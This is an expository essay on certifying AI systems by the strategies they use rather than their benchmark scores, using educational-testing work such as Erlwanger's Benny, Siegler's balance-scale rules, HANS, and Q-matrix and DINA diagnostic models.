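# Certifying AI systems by how they solve tasks rather than by their scores

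## Why a passing score does not show how the tasks were solved

Developers, buyers and regulators judge AI systems largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. A system's score is the share it gets right, which doesn't show how it reached its answers. One system can work out each problem while another earns the same score with a trick that happens to suit the test, and the difference may appear only when someone relies on them for other work. Certifying a system by its strategy means gathering evidence about its method and stating that the method is sound for a defined set of tasks. Most of the tools for this come from educational testing. Researchers there met the problem long before language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) existed, and their best-known example is a boy called Benny.

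### Benny

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes how Benny, a twelve-year-old in sixth grade, did arithmetic. Since second grade he had learned mathematics through Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a programme in which pupils worked alone through a long sequence of small objectives. Every test had a pass mark of 80 to 85 percent. Benny was in a small group that had finished more units than the rest of the class, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils. He did not appear to be one of the struggling children Erlwanger had come to the school to help.

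A pupil named Benny converted fractions to decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers and then putting in a decimal point. He wrote 2/10 as 1.2, and 5/10, 4/11 and 11/4 all as 1.5. To add decimals, he added the digits and gave the answer as many decimal places as the two numbers had in total, so he got .07 for .3 + .4. He placed the point the same way when he multiplied, which gave him the correct answer of .35 for .7 × .5. Counting places this way works for every multiplication of decimals but fails for every addition of two positive numbers that both have decimal places. On a test with only decimal multiplications, Benny would have appeared to understand decimals fully.

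Rules like these gave Benny many wrong answers, but he still passed. He knew that one quantity can be written in several forms, such as 1/2 and 2/4, and that the answer key listed only one form for each problem. So he concluded that his own answers were right and differed from the key's only in form. When his mark fell below 80 percent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. He told Erlwanger that finding answers was like "a wild goose chase".

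The testing system could not detect this. Many items required only filling in a blank or circling an option. An aide checked the answers against the key and handed the work straight back to Benny, so his teacher learned of a difficulty only if he chose to bring it to her. His classmates were mostly working on other skills, and he did not discuss his work with them. Because the objectives built on one another, his teacher inferred that a pupil this far along must have understood the earlier ones. Erlwanger blamed a programme that rewarded correct answers "regardless of how they were obtained". Benny's rules were also hard to change. Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks and spent most of that time on remedial work. Five weeks later Benny could convert 29/10 and 8/100 correctly, but he still gave .07 for .3 + .4.

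One child cannot establish how common this is, but his case shows that it can happen under frequent testing with a high pass mark, which is enough to invalidate the teacher's inference. Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, reviewed 253 later publications that cite the study and found that about a quarter of the citations use it to make the point that correct answers do not imply understanding.

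### Strategies and shortcuts

A *strategy* is a procedure for getting from a task to an answer, described precisely enough to predict its answers on new tasks. Benny's rule for adding decimals is a strategy because it predicts .0088 for .44 + .44, and Benny did say that this sum needed four numbers after the point. "Good at decimals" is too vague to be a strategy, since it predicts no particular answer. The *intended strategy* is the one the test's designers meant the task to require. A *shortcut* is a strategy that gives right answers on the test but fails on tasks that the certificate should cover.

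*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that a language model trained on the text of image-understanding tests, and never shown an image, gained 17.9 points on one benchmark and 13.1 on another. The wording of the questions gave away part of the answers, so a system that exploits such patterns can appear to understand images without using them.

Models also take shortcuts on much harder problems. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, collected 3,528 written solutions by eleven language models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, some from competitions and some from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They count a correct answer as a "hack" if an essential step relies on something experts would not accept as a strategy for that problem, such as a general formula guessed from a few cases, or an answer recalled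 from memory and checked only for consistency with the question. Experts may accept several strategies besides the reference solution. Among answers credited as correct, the share of hacks ranged from 8.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 44.1 percent for the much weaker GPT-4.1. Hacking also rose with difficulty, from 2.2 percent of solutions to textbook problems to 28.3 percent on competition problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam.

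The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. A panel of language models flagged the hacks, and compared with human experts, it missed 39 percent of them and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore call their figures lower bounds, but that holds only where hacks are common. At those error rates, false alarms outnumber misses once hacks make up less than about 30 percent of solutions, so the smaller figures could just as easily be too high. A second experiment relies less on the panel. The researchers told three of the models to derive their answers properly or abstain. Under the strictest wording, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 percent and abstentions rose from zero to 22.5 percent. The share of answers both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7 to 31.3 percent, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

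In one example from Ren and colleagues, a model was given a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, looked for primes nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because a numerical search replaced the number theory that the problem was supposed to test. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer, and the same search would work on other problems of that kind and size. The model did not use the intended strategy, but whether it used a shortcut depends on what the certificate should cover. The search is fine if the certificate covers finding such primes, but it is no evidence of skill in number theory.

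An unexpected method is not by itself a reason to refuse certification. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue this in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, using addition as an example. A general algorithm counts as competence at addition even if no human would use it, but a giant table of memorised sums does not, because it fails on any sum outside the table.

### Performance and competence

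Cognitive scientists have an older pair of terms for the gap between Benny's marks and his arithmetic. *Performance* is what a test scores, and *competence* is the underlying capacity that people usually take the score to show. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected it. Millière and Rathkopf define both terms for machines without mentioning knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

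Performance and competence can differ in either direction. A student can do well by cheating, or know the material but panic and do badly. Firestone gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity but stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Similarly, a language model may choose badly when asked whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English, but it often does better when tested by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Millière and Rathkopf take this to mean that the question required the model to judge grammar explicitly, in addition to using the skill under test.

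An assessor can therefore wrongly certify a system that has only learned the test, or wrongly reject a sound one because of an awkward question format. Most worries about benchmarks concern the first error, but a procedure that guards only against that error will reject sound systems because of how the questions are presented.

### Validity as an argument

Testing scholars discuss these issues using the term *validity*, which they define more narrowly than everyday speech does. The profession's reference work is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a particular use, so no test is valid in itself.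 For example, a mathematics test may be a good basis for placing a pupil in next year's course but a poor one for judging the teacher.

Validation therefore takes the form of an argument, as the measurement scholar Michael Kane proposed in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this approach to AI benchmarks in four steps. The researcher states exactly what the score should show, lists the conditions under which it would show that, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the claim to what the evidence supports.

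Their treatment of the simplest claim makes plain what a score can carry. Let $D$ be a set of test items $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, let $f(x_i)$ be the system's answer, and let $\ell$ be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The error rate on the test is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

This number is a good estimate of the error rate on further tasks if the items are independent of the system (its developers did not train it on them), are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. The formula uses only the system's answers, so two strategies that agree on every item in $D$ get the same score, however much they differ on other items. Suppose a test had 85 multiplications of decimals and 15 additions. Benny's way of placing the decimal point would score 85 percent and pass, and it would score about 85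 percent on new tests with the same mix. On a test with 15 multiplications and 85 additions, it would score 15 percent, which no one could predict from the first score alone.

A claim that reaches past the test's own mix of tasks needs other support, and AERA, APA and NCME sort that support into five kinds:

- **Test content:** whether the items cover the subject properly, usually in the judgement of experts.
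- **Response processes:** whether test-takers answer the items in the way the interpretation assumes.
- **Internal structure:** whether the relations among items fit the theory, so that items meant to measure one skill go together.
- **Relations to other variables:** whether scores agree with other measures of the same ability, and agree less with measures of different ones.
- **Consequences of testing:** whether the promised benefits appear, and whether any harm traces back to a flaw in the test.

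Scores on AI benchmarks do not seem to relate to each other as the benchmarks' labels suggest they should. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings were often as strongly correlated between two benchmarks for different capabilities as between two for the same capability. A label such as "reasoning" may therefore be a poor guide to what separates high-scoring models from low-scoring ones.

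The most direct evidence of a test-taker's strategy comes from the *response process*, which is what the test-taker does, mentally or otherwise, between reading an item and answering it. If a test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, someone has to check whether test-takers reason about the material or follow a routine that works only on those items. Assessors can ask them how they reached an answer, keep successive drafts, or record eye movements and response times. Erlwanger gathered this kind of evidence in his interviews, and with a few questions he learned what the school had not learned from years of marks.

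Evidence of how test-takers solve problems is rare even for human tests. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, cite a review that found it in only 1.8 percent of the papers examined, partly because many tests don't need it. If the claim is only that a test-taker gets such problems right, how they do it does not matter. If the claim mentions the process, AERA, APA and NCME require evidence about the process. People who read a benchmark score as a sign of "reasoning" or "understanding" are making a claim about process, often without noticing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes a comparison with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small movements of its handler. A language model may likewise be responding to regularities in the text of the questions. Researchers have begun to collect process evidence for models,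 for instance by comparing their answers with their stated rules on ConceptARC's visual puzzles.

### What a strategy certificate would state

A *strategy certificate* is a statement that a named system solves a defined set of tasks by an acceptable strategy, under stated conditions and with a stated error rate. Benny's record showed only that he had scored 80 percent or better on each unit. To certify his strategy, someone would have had to state that he adds decimals by a method that respects place value, for numbers up to a given length, with a given number of slips per hundred. Anyone who had asked him to add .3 and .4 and heard his reasons would have known that he did not use such a method.

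For some uses the score is enough. A company that sorts one kind of form, and tests its system on a large fresh sample of those forms, can rely on the error rate as long as the forms stay the same. The certificate is worth having when the work will differ from the test in ways nobody can list beforehand. Benny faced such a case when he measured his own height at 157.5 cm and a friend's at 145.5 cm. He knew the total was 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30. In most uses outside a test, there is no known total to compare with and no answer key to adjust to.

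*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which 38 language models answered graduate economics questions with and without an added irrelevant passage. The passage cut accuracy from 62 to 49 percent, but the explanations stayed as coherent as before. The drop alone does not show whether the models had relied on a shortcut or had a sound method that the passage disrupted. A buyer would want to know which, because a sound method may need only cleaner input, while a shortcut will fail again elsewhere.

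To write such a certificate, an assessor first lists the strategies, good and bad, that the system might plausibly use, and writes test items on which they lead to different answers. The assessor then maps each item to the skills it requires and estimates from the pattern of right and wrong answers which skills the system has. Next, the assessor examines the system's explanations and work records and, where access allows, the computation inside the network. Because these methods were developed for students, the assessor must also check which of their assumptions hold for a neural network. The assessor decides whether to certify the system, and for which tasks, only after these checks.

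## Listing the rival strategies and writing items that tell them apart

### Stating the claim

Before writing any test items, the assessor has to settle what a strategy certificate will claim. The claim should specify the tasks covered, the strategies that would pass and the strategies that would fail. For example, the claim could be that the system subtracts whole numbers of up to four digits by a method that handles borrowing, including borrowing across a zero, and not by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. "The system understands subtraction" specifies none of these things. Including the wrong method in the claim lets the assessor work out the answers that method would produce. It gives 45 for 52 − 17, so a system that answers 35 did not use it on that problem.

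The assessor should first set the range of tasks the certificate covers, based on the system's intended use. The range matters because a system that always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would pass if the certificate covered only subtractions without borrowing. Anyone who sets the range after the test will be tempted to include only the tasks the system did well.

Let $T$ be the set of tasks covered, $s(x)$ the answer that strategy $s$ gives to task $x$, and $y(x)$ the right answer. A strategy passes if $s(x) = y(x)$ for all but an agreed small share of $T$. A *separating item* for strategies $s$ and $s'$ is a test item on which $s(x) \neq s'(x)$. The test needs separating items for every pair in which one strategy passes and the other fails. It doesn't need them for two passing strategies, since either would earn the certificate, and distinguishing two failing strategies is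 useful only for repairing the system.

### Whether an unhuman method may pass

An assessor could require a system to solve the tasks roughly as a competent person would, or only require its method to work reliably across them. Millière and Rathkopf reject the first standard, as their addition example suggests. They call it "mechanistic chauvinism", a form of anthropocentric bias. A method can also resemble human reasoning and still be unreliable, since people do use faulty methods, such as Benny's rules for decimals or always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger.

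However, people who depend on a system need to predict where it will fail and check its work, and both are easier when it uses a familiar method. A teacher knows that column subtraction tends to go wrong at zeros and can look there. Nobody knows where an unfamiliar method tends to go wrong, so the same test result is weaker evidence of how the system will do on tasks outside the test.

That is a good reason to ask for more evidence when the method is strange, but it doesn't show that the method has to be human. Predicting and checking require a description of the method, and some non-human methods are easy to describe. The numerical search for six consecutive primes, for example, is easier to describe than a lot of expert human judgement.

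Reliability across the intended tasks is therefore the better standard, as long as someone can describe the method precisely enough to predict its answers. If nobody can, the assessor may still report an error rate but has no strategy to certify. Some uses have further requirements, which the assessor should list separately in the claim. For example, a doctor may have to understand the reasons for a diagnosis before acting on it.

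### Finding the rivals

An assessor can find many rival strategies through a *task analysis*, which means listing each piece of information and each step that a correct solution uses, then working out what a solver would answer after ignoring one of them or getting it wrong. For example, column subtraction requires noticing which digit is on top. A solver who ignores this will subtract the smaller digit from the larger, even when the smaller one is on top.

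Researchers have also collected wrong procedures from pupils' work. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described BUGGY, a computer program that represents a pupil's subtraction as the correct procedure with faulty parts, or *bugs*. Brown and Van Lehn report that their group used BUGGY and its successor DEBUGGY to analyse the work of thousands of students, and built up an extensive catalogue of precisely defined bugs. The catalogue is useful for writing tests because the bugs are defined precisely enough for an assessor to apply one to any new problem and see what answer it produces. The table does this for two bugs. In the first, the pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger. In the second, a pupil who has to borrow from a zero changes it to a nine but forgets to take one from the next column.

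| Problem | Correct method | Smaller from larger | Faulty borrowing from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| 403 − 125 | 278 | 322 | 378 |

A test made up of problems like 58 − 23 would not tell the methods apart. Problems like 52 − 17 can identify pupils who subtract the smaller digit from the larger, but not those who mishandle zeros. On 403 − 125, each method gives a different answer.

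Identifying a bug takes more than one wrong answer. Elbulok (2021), in *A Cognitively Diagnostic Modeling Approach to Diagnosing Misconceptions and Subskills*, gives the example of 26 − 17. A pupil who answers 8 has probably miscounted by one and won't repeat the error, while a pupil who answers 11, and makes the same kind of error on similar problems, has a misconception. Marking both answers as wrong loses this difference. Elbulok cites a 2011 study by Lee and Corter in which diagnosis became more accurate when their statistical model included the specific wrong answers. The wrong options in a multiple-choice test should therefore be the answers that the rival strategies would give.

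Catalogues of bugs are incomplete. According to Orey and Burton's *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (1992), such programs failed to diagnose about half of the children. Brown and Van Lehn hoped to predict bugs instead of only collecting them. They proposed that a pupil with an incomplete procedure improvises a repair when he reaches a step he can't carry out, and that this repair produces the systematic error. This suggests that an assessor could look for the places where a solver with partial knowledge would get stuck.

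Wrong answers can suggest rival strategies even when nobody has a theory about them. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people up to 75 visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and draws the resulting coloured grid. People who got a puzzle wrong often drew the same wrong grid. Ahn and colleagues counted an error as common only if at least five people submitted identical grids on their first attempt. There are so many possible grids that such agreement would hardly ever happen by chance, so it suggests a shared misreading of the rule. An assessor could list that misreading as a rival and design new puzzles to test for it.

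For AI systems, the list must also include strategies a schoolteacher would not think of, such as recalling a published answer or guessing from the wording of the options.

### Siegler's balance scale

The psychologist Robert Siegler built the classic test of this kind in *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development* (1976). A child looks at a beam on a central pivot, with equally spaced pegs along each arm. The experimenter holds the beam still, puts some weights on one peg on each side, and asks whether the beam will tip left, tip right or balance when released. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot. The side with the larger product, called the *torque*, goes down.

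Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules. He arrived at them by interviewing children about their solutions, according to *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007).

- **Rule I:** compare the numbers of weights and ignore distance.
- **Rule II:** compare the numbers of weights, and look at distance only if they are equal.
- **Rule III:** consider both weight and distance, and guess if they point to different sides.
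- **Rule IV:** compare the torques.

He then sorted the problems into six types. Both sides are identical in a balance problem, only the weights differ in a weight problem, and only the distances differ in a distance problem. In the three conflict types, one side has more weight and the other has more distance. The beam tips towards the greater weight in a conflict-weight problem, tips towards the greater distance in a conflict-distance problem, and stays level in a conflict-balance problem. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) gives the percentage of correct answers that each rule should produce on each type. The last row adds the average for a test with equal numbers of all six types.

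| Problem type | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| **Average** | **50** | **66.7** | **66.7** | **100** |

A child using Rule II follows a definite procedure throughout, and a child using Rule III guesses on half the problems, yet both get the same average score. A longer test with the same mix of problems would not tell them apart. Their scores on each type of conflict problem would, because the child using Rule II gets every conflict-weight problem right and all the other conflict problems wrong, while the child using Rule III gets about a third of each type right.

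The conflict-weight row also shows what Schmidt and Ling (1996), in *A Decision-Tree Model of Balance Scale Development*, describe as U-shaped development. Children who move from Rule II to Rule III drop from 100 to 33 percent correct on these problems. They have noticed that distance always matters but can't yet combine it with weight, so they guess on problems they used to get right for a poor reason. Anyone who judged them on conflict-weight problems alone would conclude that they had got worse.

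In a 1981 version of the test, Siegler gave each child 24 problems, four of each type. He credited the child with a rule if fewer than four answers departed from it, and about 90 percent of the children fitted one of the four rules, according to McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*. A child who guessed at random on every problem would meet this standard for Rule I less than once in ten million attempts. It is much easier to mistake one rule for another. Rules I and II differ only on the four distance problems, so a child who uses Rule II but mistakenly answers "balance" on one of them is within the limit for both rules.

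### Separating items for AI systems

The same design exposed a shortcut in language models in 2019. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. R. Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen suspected that models answered yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. The standard training set, MNLI, did little to discourage this shortcut. By their count, it gives the right answer in 2,158 MNLI examples and the wrong one in only 261.

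They therefore wrote HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. On half of them, this shortcut or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84 percent on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, BERT and three other models were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10 percent when it gave the wrong one. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so scores that low are evidence of a particular wrong strategy, just as a score of zero on distance problems is evidence of Rule I. The overall HANS score would not have shown this, because a model that always took the shortcut would score 50 percent, the same as a model that guessed.

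McCoy and colleagues also found that the models did much better on HANS after training on similar examples. If an assessor publishes separating items, developers may soon train on them, and a good score is then weaker evidence that a model no longer uses the shortcut on other kinds of sentence.

Also in 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found a shortcut in an image classifier that recognised horses about as well as a deep neural network did. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its data carried a photographer's copyright tag, and the classifier relied on the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier reported a horse. The edited pictures are separating items, because a system that relies on the animal and one that relies on the tag give different answers.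 The researchers discovered the tag's role by using a technique that marks the pixels contributing most to a decision, rather than by guessing beforehand that the tag mattered.

More recent tests alter mathematics problems so that a familiar method no longer works. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems from a benchmark of competition mathematics and wrote two new versions of each, one that the original method still solves and one that it doesn't. A model that had memorised only the answer should fail on both, while a model that applies a familiar method without checking whether it fits should fail only on the second. When the method no longer fitted, accuracy fell by about 16 points for OpenAI's o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some of that drop may reflect harder problems. The old method often leads to a particular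 wrong answer, so an assessor can help to settle this by calculating that answer in advance and checking how often the model gives it.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) also controlled what the models had practised. They wrote 40 templates that generate problems in six areas of mathematics, with each template meant to require a single strategy. After training a model on simple problems from a template, they could test it on more complex ones from the same template to see whether it had learned a general method or one that works only on problems of a fixed size. They could also test whether it combined two strategies practised separately. For instance, a model that had practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials might have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

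Another kind of test problem requires a new approach. One practice problem asks how many five-letter words can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a solver can count case by case according to the number of c's. The matching test problem asks for the number of words of length $n$ when there are three different letters and $n-1$ copies of each. Counting by cases becomes unwieldy as $n$ grows. Without the limit on copies there would be $3^n$ words, and only three of them need $n$ copies of one letter, so the answer is $3^n - 3$. Qwen models improved markedly on more complex versions of what they had practised, much less on combined problems, and little or not at all on problems that needed a new approach.

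These results are harder to interpret than the HANS scores. Counting by cases also gives $3^n - 3$ when done correctly, so the two methods differ in effort but not in their answers. A wrong answer doesn't show which method the model tried. Sun and colleagues also read the written reasoning of leading models and found that some errors on complex problems occurred because the models avoided tedious calculations. In other cases the model had found the right answer early and then abandoned it while checking. A model with a sound method could make either kind of error. The scores are for models from mid-2025, but the design still works for anyone who can train the model under test. An assessor who receives a finished model usually can't tell which problems are unfamiliar to it.

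### Rivals that nobody listed

Separating items can only tell apart strategies that someone has thought of, and Siegler's list was incomplete. In *The Balance-Scale Dilemma*, Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues (1989) examined the criticism that his method ignores other rules people use. One of these is to add weight and distance on each side instead of multiplying them. In a related rule, the child mentally moves the larger pile outwards and removes a weight at each step. Jansen and colleagues report that these two rules are among the most common from the age of eleven.

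Adding weight and distance often gives the right answer. With three weights at distance 2 on the left and two weights at distance 4 on the right, the sums are 5 and 6 and the torques are 6 and 8, so both adding and multiplying predict that the right side goes down. If every conflict problem were like this, a child who adds would score 100 percent and appear to use Rule IV. A better item has four weights at distance 1 on the left and two weights at distance 3 on the right. A child who looks only at weight answers "left", a child who adds gets 5 on both sides and answers "balance", and a child who multiplies gets 4 and 6 and answers "right". Hofman and colleagues therefore split each type of conflict problem into those that addition solves and those that it doesn't.

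The answer format can also hide rival strategies. Filion and Sirois (2021, *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*) asked children separately what each arm of the scale would do. Nine of the twenty children aged four and five gave at least one physically impossible answer, most often that both arms would go down. None of the twenty children aged nine and ten did. The usual three options would have forced the younger children to choose a possible outcome, and their answers might have looked like a simple rule or guessing. The study is small, but it is a good reason to let a system answer freely at least once before giving it fixed options.

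Some solvers may not follow a single rule. Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well asked 22 university students who did not know the torque rule to work it out from a series of problems. Before they found the rule, the students used a mixture of methods, including comparing problems with ones they remembered and applying numerical rules that worked only in some cases. A test that assigns each person a single rule would misdescribe these students.

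McClelland and Jenkins describe a small neural network that learned the balance-scale task by adjusting the strengths of its connections. Nobody programmed Siegler's rules into it, yet it passed through stages that resemble them. Such a network can also be hard to distinguish from a rule-user if all the problems of one type are alike. Schmidt and Ling note that it did better when the torques on the two sides were further apart, which makes no difference to a child who strictly follows Rule I or II. Varying the difference in torque within each problem type therefore distinguishes a fixed rule from a gradual weighing of the evidence.

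Hofman and colleagues used that variation in two groups of children. Fixed rules best explained the answers of 779 children who took a test on paper. The rules did not explain the answers of 566 children who played an online game with a twenty-second limit, rewards and immediate feedback. Those children's accuracy depended partly on the size of the gap. The two groups also differed in age and practice, so the game's format may not be the cause. Still, an assessor should not assume that people who use a strategy on an untimed test will also use it under time pressure. The same caution applies to an AI system tested with one time or computing budget and used with another.

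An assessor can at least report how many answers fit none of the listed strategies. Filion and Sirois cite a figure of 88 percent for the share of children whose reasoning fits Siegler's four rules, which leaves 12 percent unexplained. If the unexplained share is large, the assessor has reason to look for more strategies and write more items, whatever the overall score. A small share is reassuring only if the items could have revealed a strategy missing from the list. For example, if addition solved every conflict problem on a test, the assessor would count all the children who add as users of Rule IV, and the unexplained share would be zero.

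## Mapping test items to the skills they require

Separating items distinguish one complete procedure from another, but a solver may have some of the skills a sound procedure needs and lack others. A student who can subtract fractions but can't borrow will get some problems right and others wrong. To learn anything from that pattern, an assessor has to know which skills each problem requires. Testing researchers call each skill or piece of knowledge an *attribute*. They record the requirements in a *Q-matrix*, a table with a row for each item and a column for each attribute. A 1 means the item requires the attribute, and a 0 means it doesn't. They use this table and a solver's answers to infer the solver's *mastery profile*, a list showing which attributes the solver has and which it lacks.

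### Tatsuoka's rule space

The Q-matrix comes from Kikumi Tatsuoka's work at the University of Illinois in the 1980s on students' errors with fractions. In *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis* (1987), she used it to work out which items a student who lacks a particular skill would miss. For example, a student who can do everything except borrow should fail every problem that needs borrowing and pass all the others. She derived 39 such patterns for a 40-item test of fraction subtraction.

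Students also make careless mistakes, so few match a pattern exactly. Tatsuoka therefore plotted each student's answers as a point on a plane, which she called *rule space*. One coordinate is the student's estimated proficiency. The other measures how unusual the answers are, and is high for a student who misses easy items but gets hard ones right. Each of the 39 patterns has its own point, and students with the corresponding skill gap should be scattered around it. The procedure assigns a student to the most probable of the nearby patterns, or to none if they are all too far away. It classified almost 90 percent of 535 students, but that figure doesn't measure how many diagnoses were right. With 39 patterns spread across the plane, some students would land near one by chance.

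A student can correctly subtract one mixed number from another, such as 2 7/12 from 4 4/12, either by keeping the whole numbers and fractions separate and borrowing where necessary, or by first converting both numbers to improper fractions. The students Tatsuoka classified under each method had similar proficiency, so their total scores would not have shown which method they used. Quite a few other students kept the parts separate on easy problems and switched to improper fractions when they would have had to borrow. Tatsuoka had derived her patterns for each method separately, so she left these students undiagnosed.

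### One problem, two rows

A Q-matrix can allow for both methods if each item has a row for each strategy. That is how de la Torre and Douglas (2008), in *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis*, analysed 15 of the fraction problems, with answers from 2,144 students. For 4 4/12 − 2 7/12, a student who borrows takes one from the 4 and adds it to the fraction as 12/12:

$$4\tfrac{4}{12}-2\tfrac{7}{12}=3\tfrac{16}{12}-2\tfrac{7}{12}=1\tfrac{9}{12}=1\tfrac{3}{4}$$

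A student who uses improper fractions writes everything in twelfths:

$$4\tfrac{4}{12}-2\tfrac{7}{12}=\tfrac{52}{12}-\tfrac{31}{12}=\tfrac{21}{12}=1\tfrac{3}{4}$$

De la Torre and Douglas list seven attributes for the whole test. The table gives the ones this problem requires under each strategy.

| Attribute | Borrowing | Improper fractions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subtract one fraction from another | 1 | 1 |
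| 2. Simplify | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Separate the whole number from the fraction | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Borrow one from the whole number | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Convert a whole number to a fraction | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Convert a mixed number to a fraction | 0 | 1 |
| 7. Borrow between columns | 0 | 0 |

The item's row is therefore (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) in the matrix for borrowing and (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) in the matrix for improper fractions. Attribute 7 is 0 because 52 − 31 needs no borrowing between the tens and the units. The list has no separate attribute for turning 21/12 back into a mixed number, so that step has to count as simplifying.

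In this model, a student should get the item right if they have every attribute in at least one of the two rows. Unless the student guessed, a right answer is evidence that they have attributes 1 and 2. It doesn't show whether they also have attributes 3 and 4, or attribute 6.

A row also doesn't record the order of the steps or faulty versions of them. *Exploring the Logic of Tatsuoka's Rule-Space Model for Test Development and Analysis* (Gierl, Leighton and Hunka, 2000) therefore describes attributes as the building blocks of strategies, not as strategies themselves. Tatsuoka mentions that 2.8 percent of students always added 10 to the numerator when they borrowed, whatever the denominator was. These students would get 4 3/10 − 2 7/10 right, because ten tenths make one. On 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 they would write 3 14/12 and answer 1 7/12. Both problems have the same row in the matrix for borrowing,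 so an assessor who chose items by their rows alone could miss the error, and still needs separating items as well as a Q-matrix.

### When a matrix can tell profiles apart

The simplest common model for using a Q-matrix is the *DINA model*, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It assumes that a solver needs all of an item's attributes to get it right, apart from slips and guesses. Let $\alpha_k$ be 1 if the solver has attribute $k$ and 0 if not, and let $q_{jk}$ be the matrix entry for item $j$ and attribute $k$. Without slips or guesses, the solver's result on item $j$ is

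$$\eta_j=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k^{\,q_{jk}},$$

which is 0 if the solver lacks anything the item requires and 1 otherwise. With $K$ attributes there are $2^K$ possible profiles. If two profiles give the same $\eta_j$ on every item, the test can't tell them apart, however many people take it.

A *complete* matrix separates all the profiles. Under the DINA model, according to Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, a matrix is complete only if each attribute has at least one item that requires that attribute alone. Take a test of three attributes, ignoring the separation of whole numbers to keep the example small:

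| Item | Subtract fractions | Simplify | Borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/7 − 2/7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5/8 − 3/8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 1/5 − 1 3/5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simplify 6/8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rewrite 4 4/12 with 3 as the whole number | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first four items all require subtraction. A student who can't subtract fractions fails all four, whether or not they can simplify or borrow, so those items sort the eight possible profiles into only five classes. The last two items make the matrix complete, so all eight profiles give different results. A test in which every item requires subtraction can't be complete if it also covers simplifying or borrowing.

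An incomplete matrix may still be good enough if some profiles never occur. Gierl and colleagues recommend arranging the attributes in a hierarchy that shows which ones a student must learn first. If nobody learns to simplify or borrow before learning to subtract fractions, only five profiles exist and the first four items separate them all. A teacher may have good reason to assume that pupils learn in this order, but that doesn't show that a neural network does.

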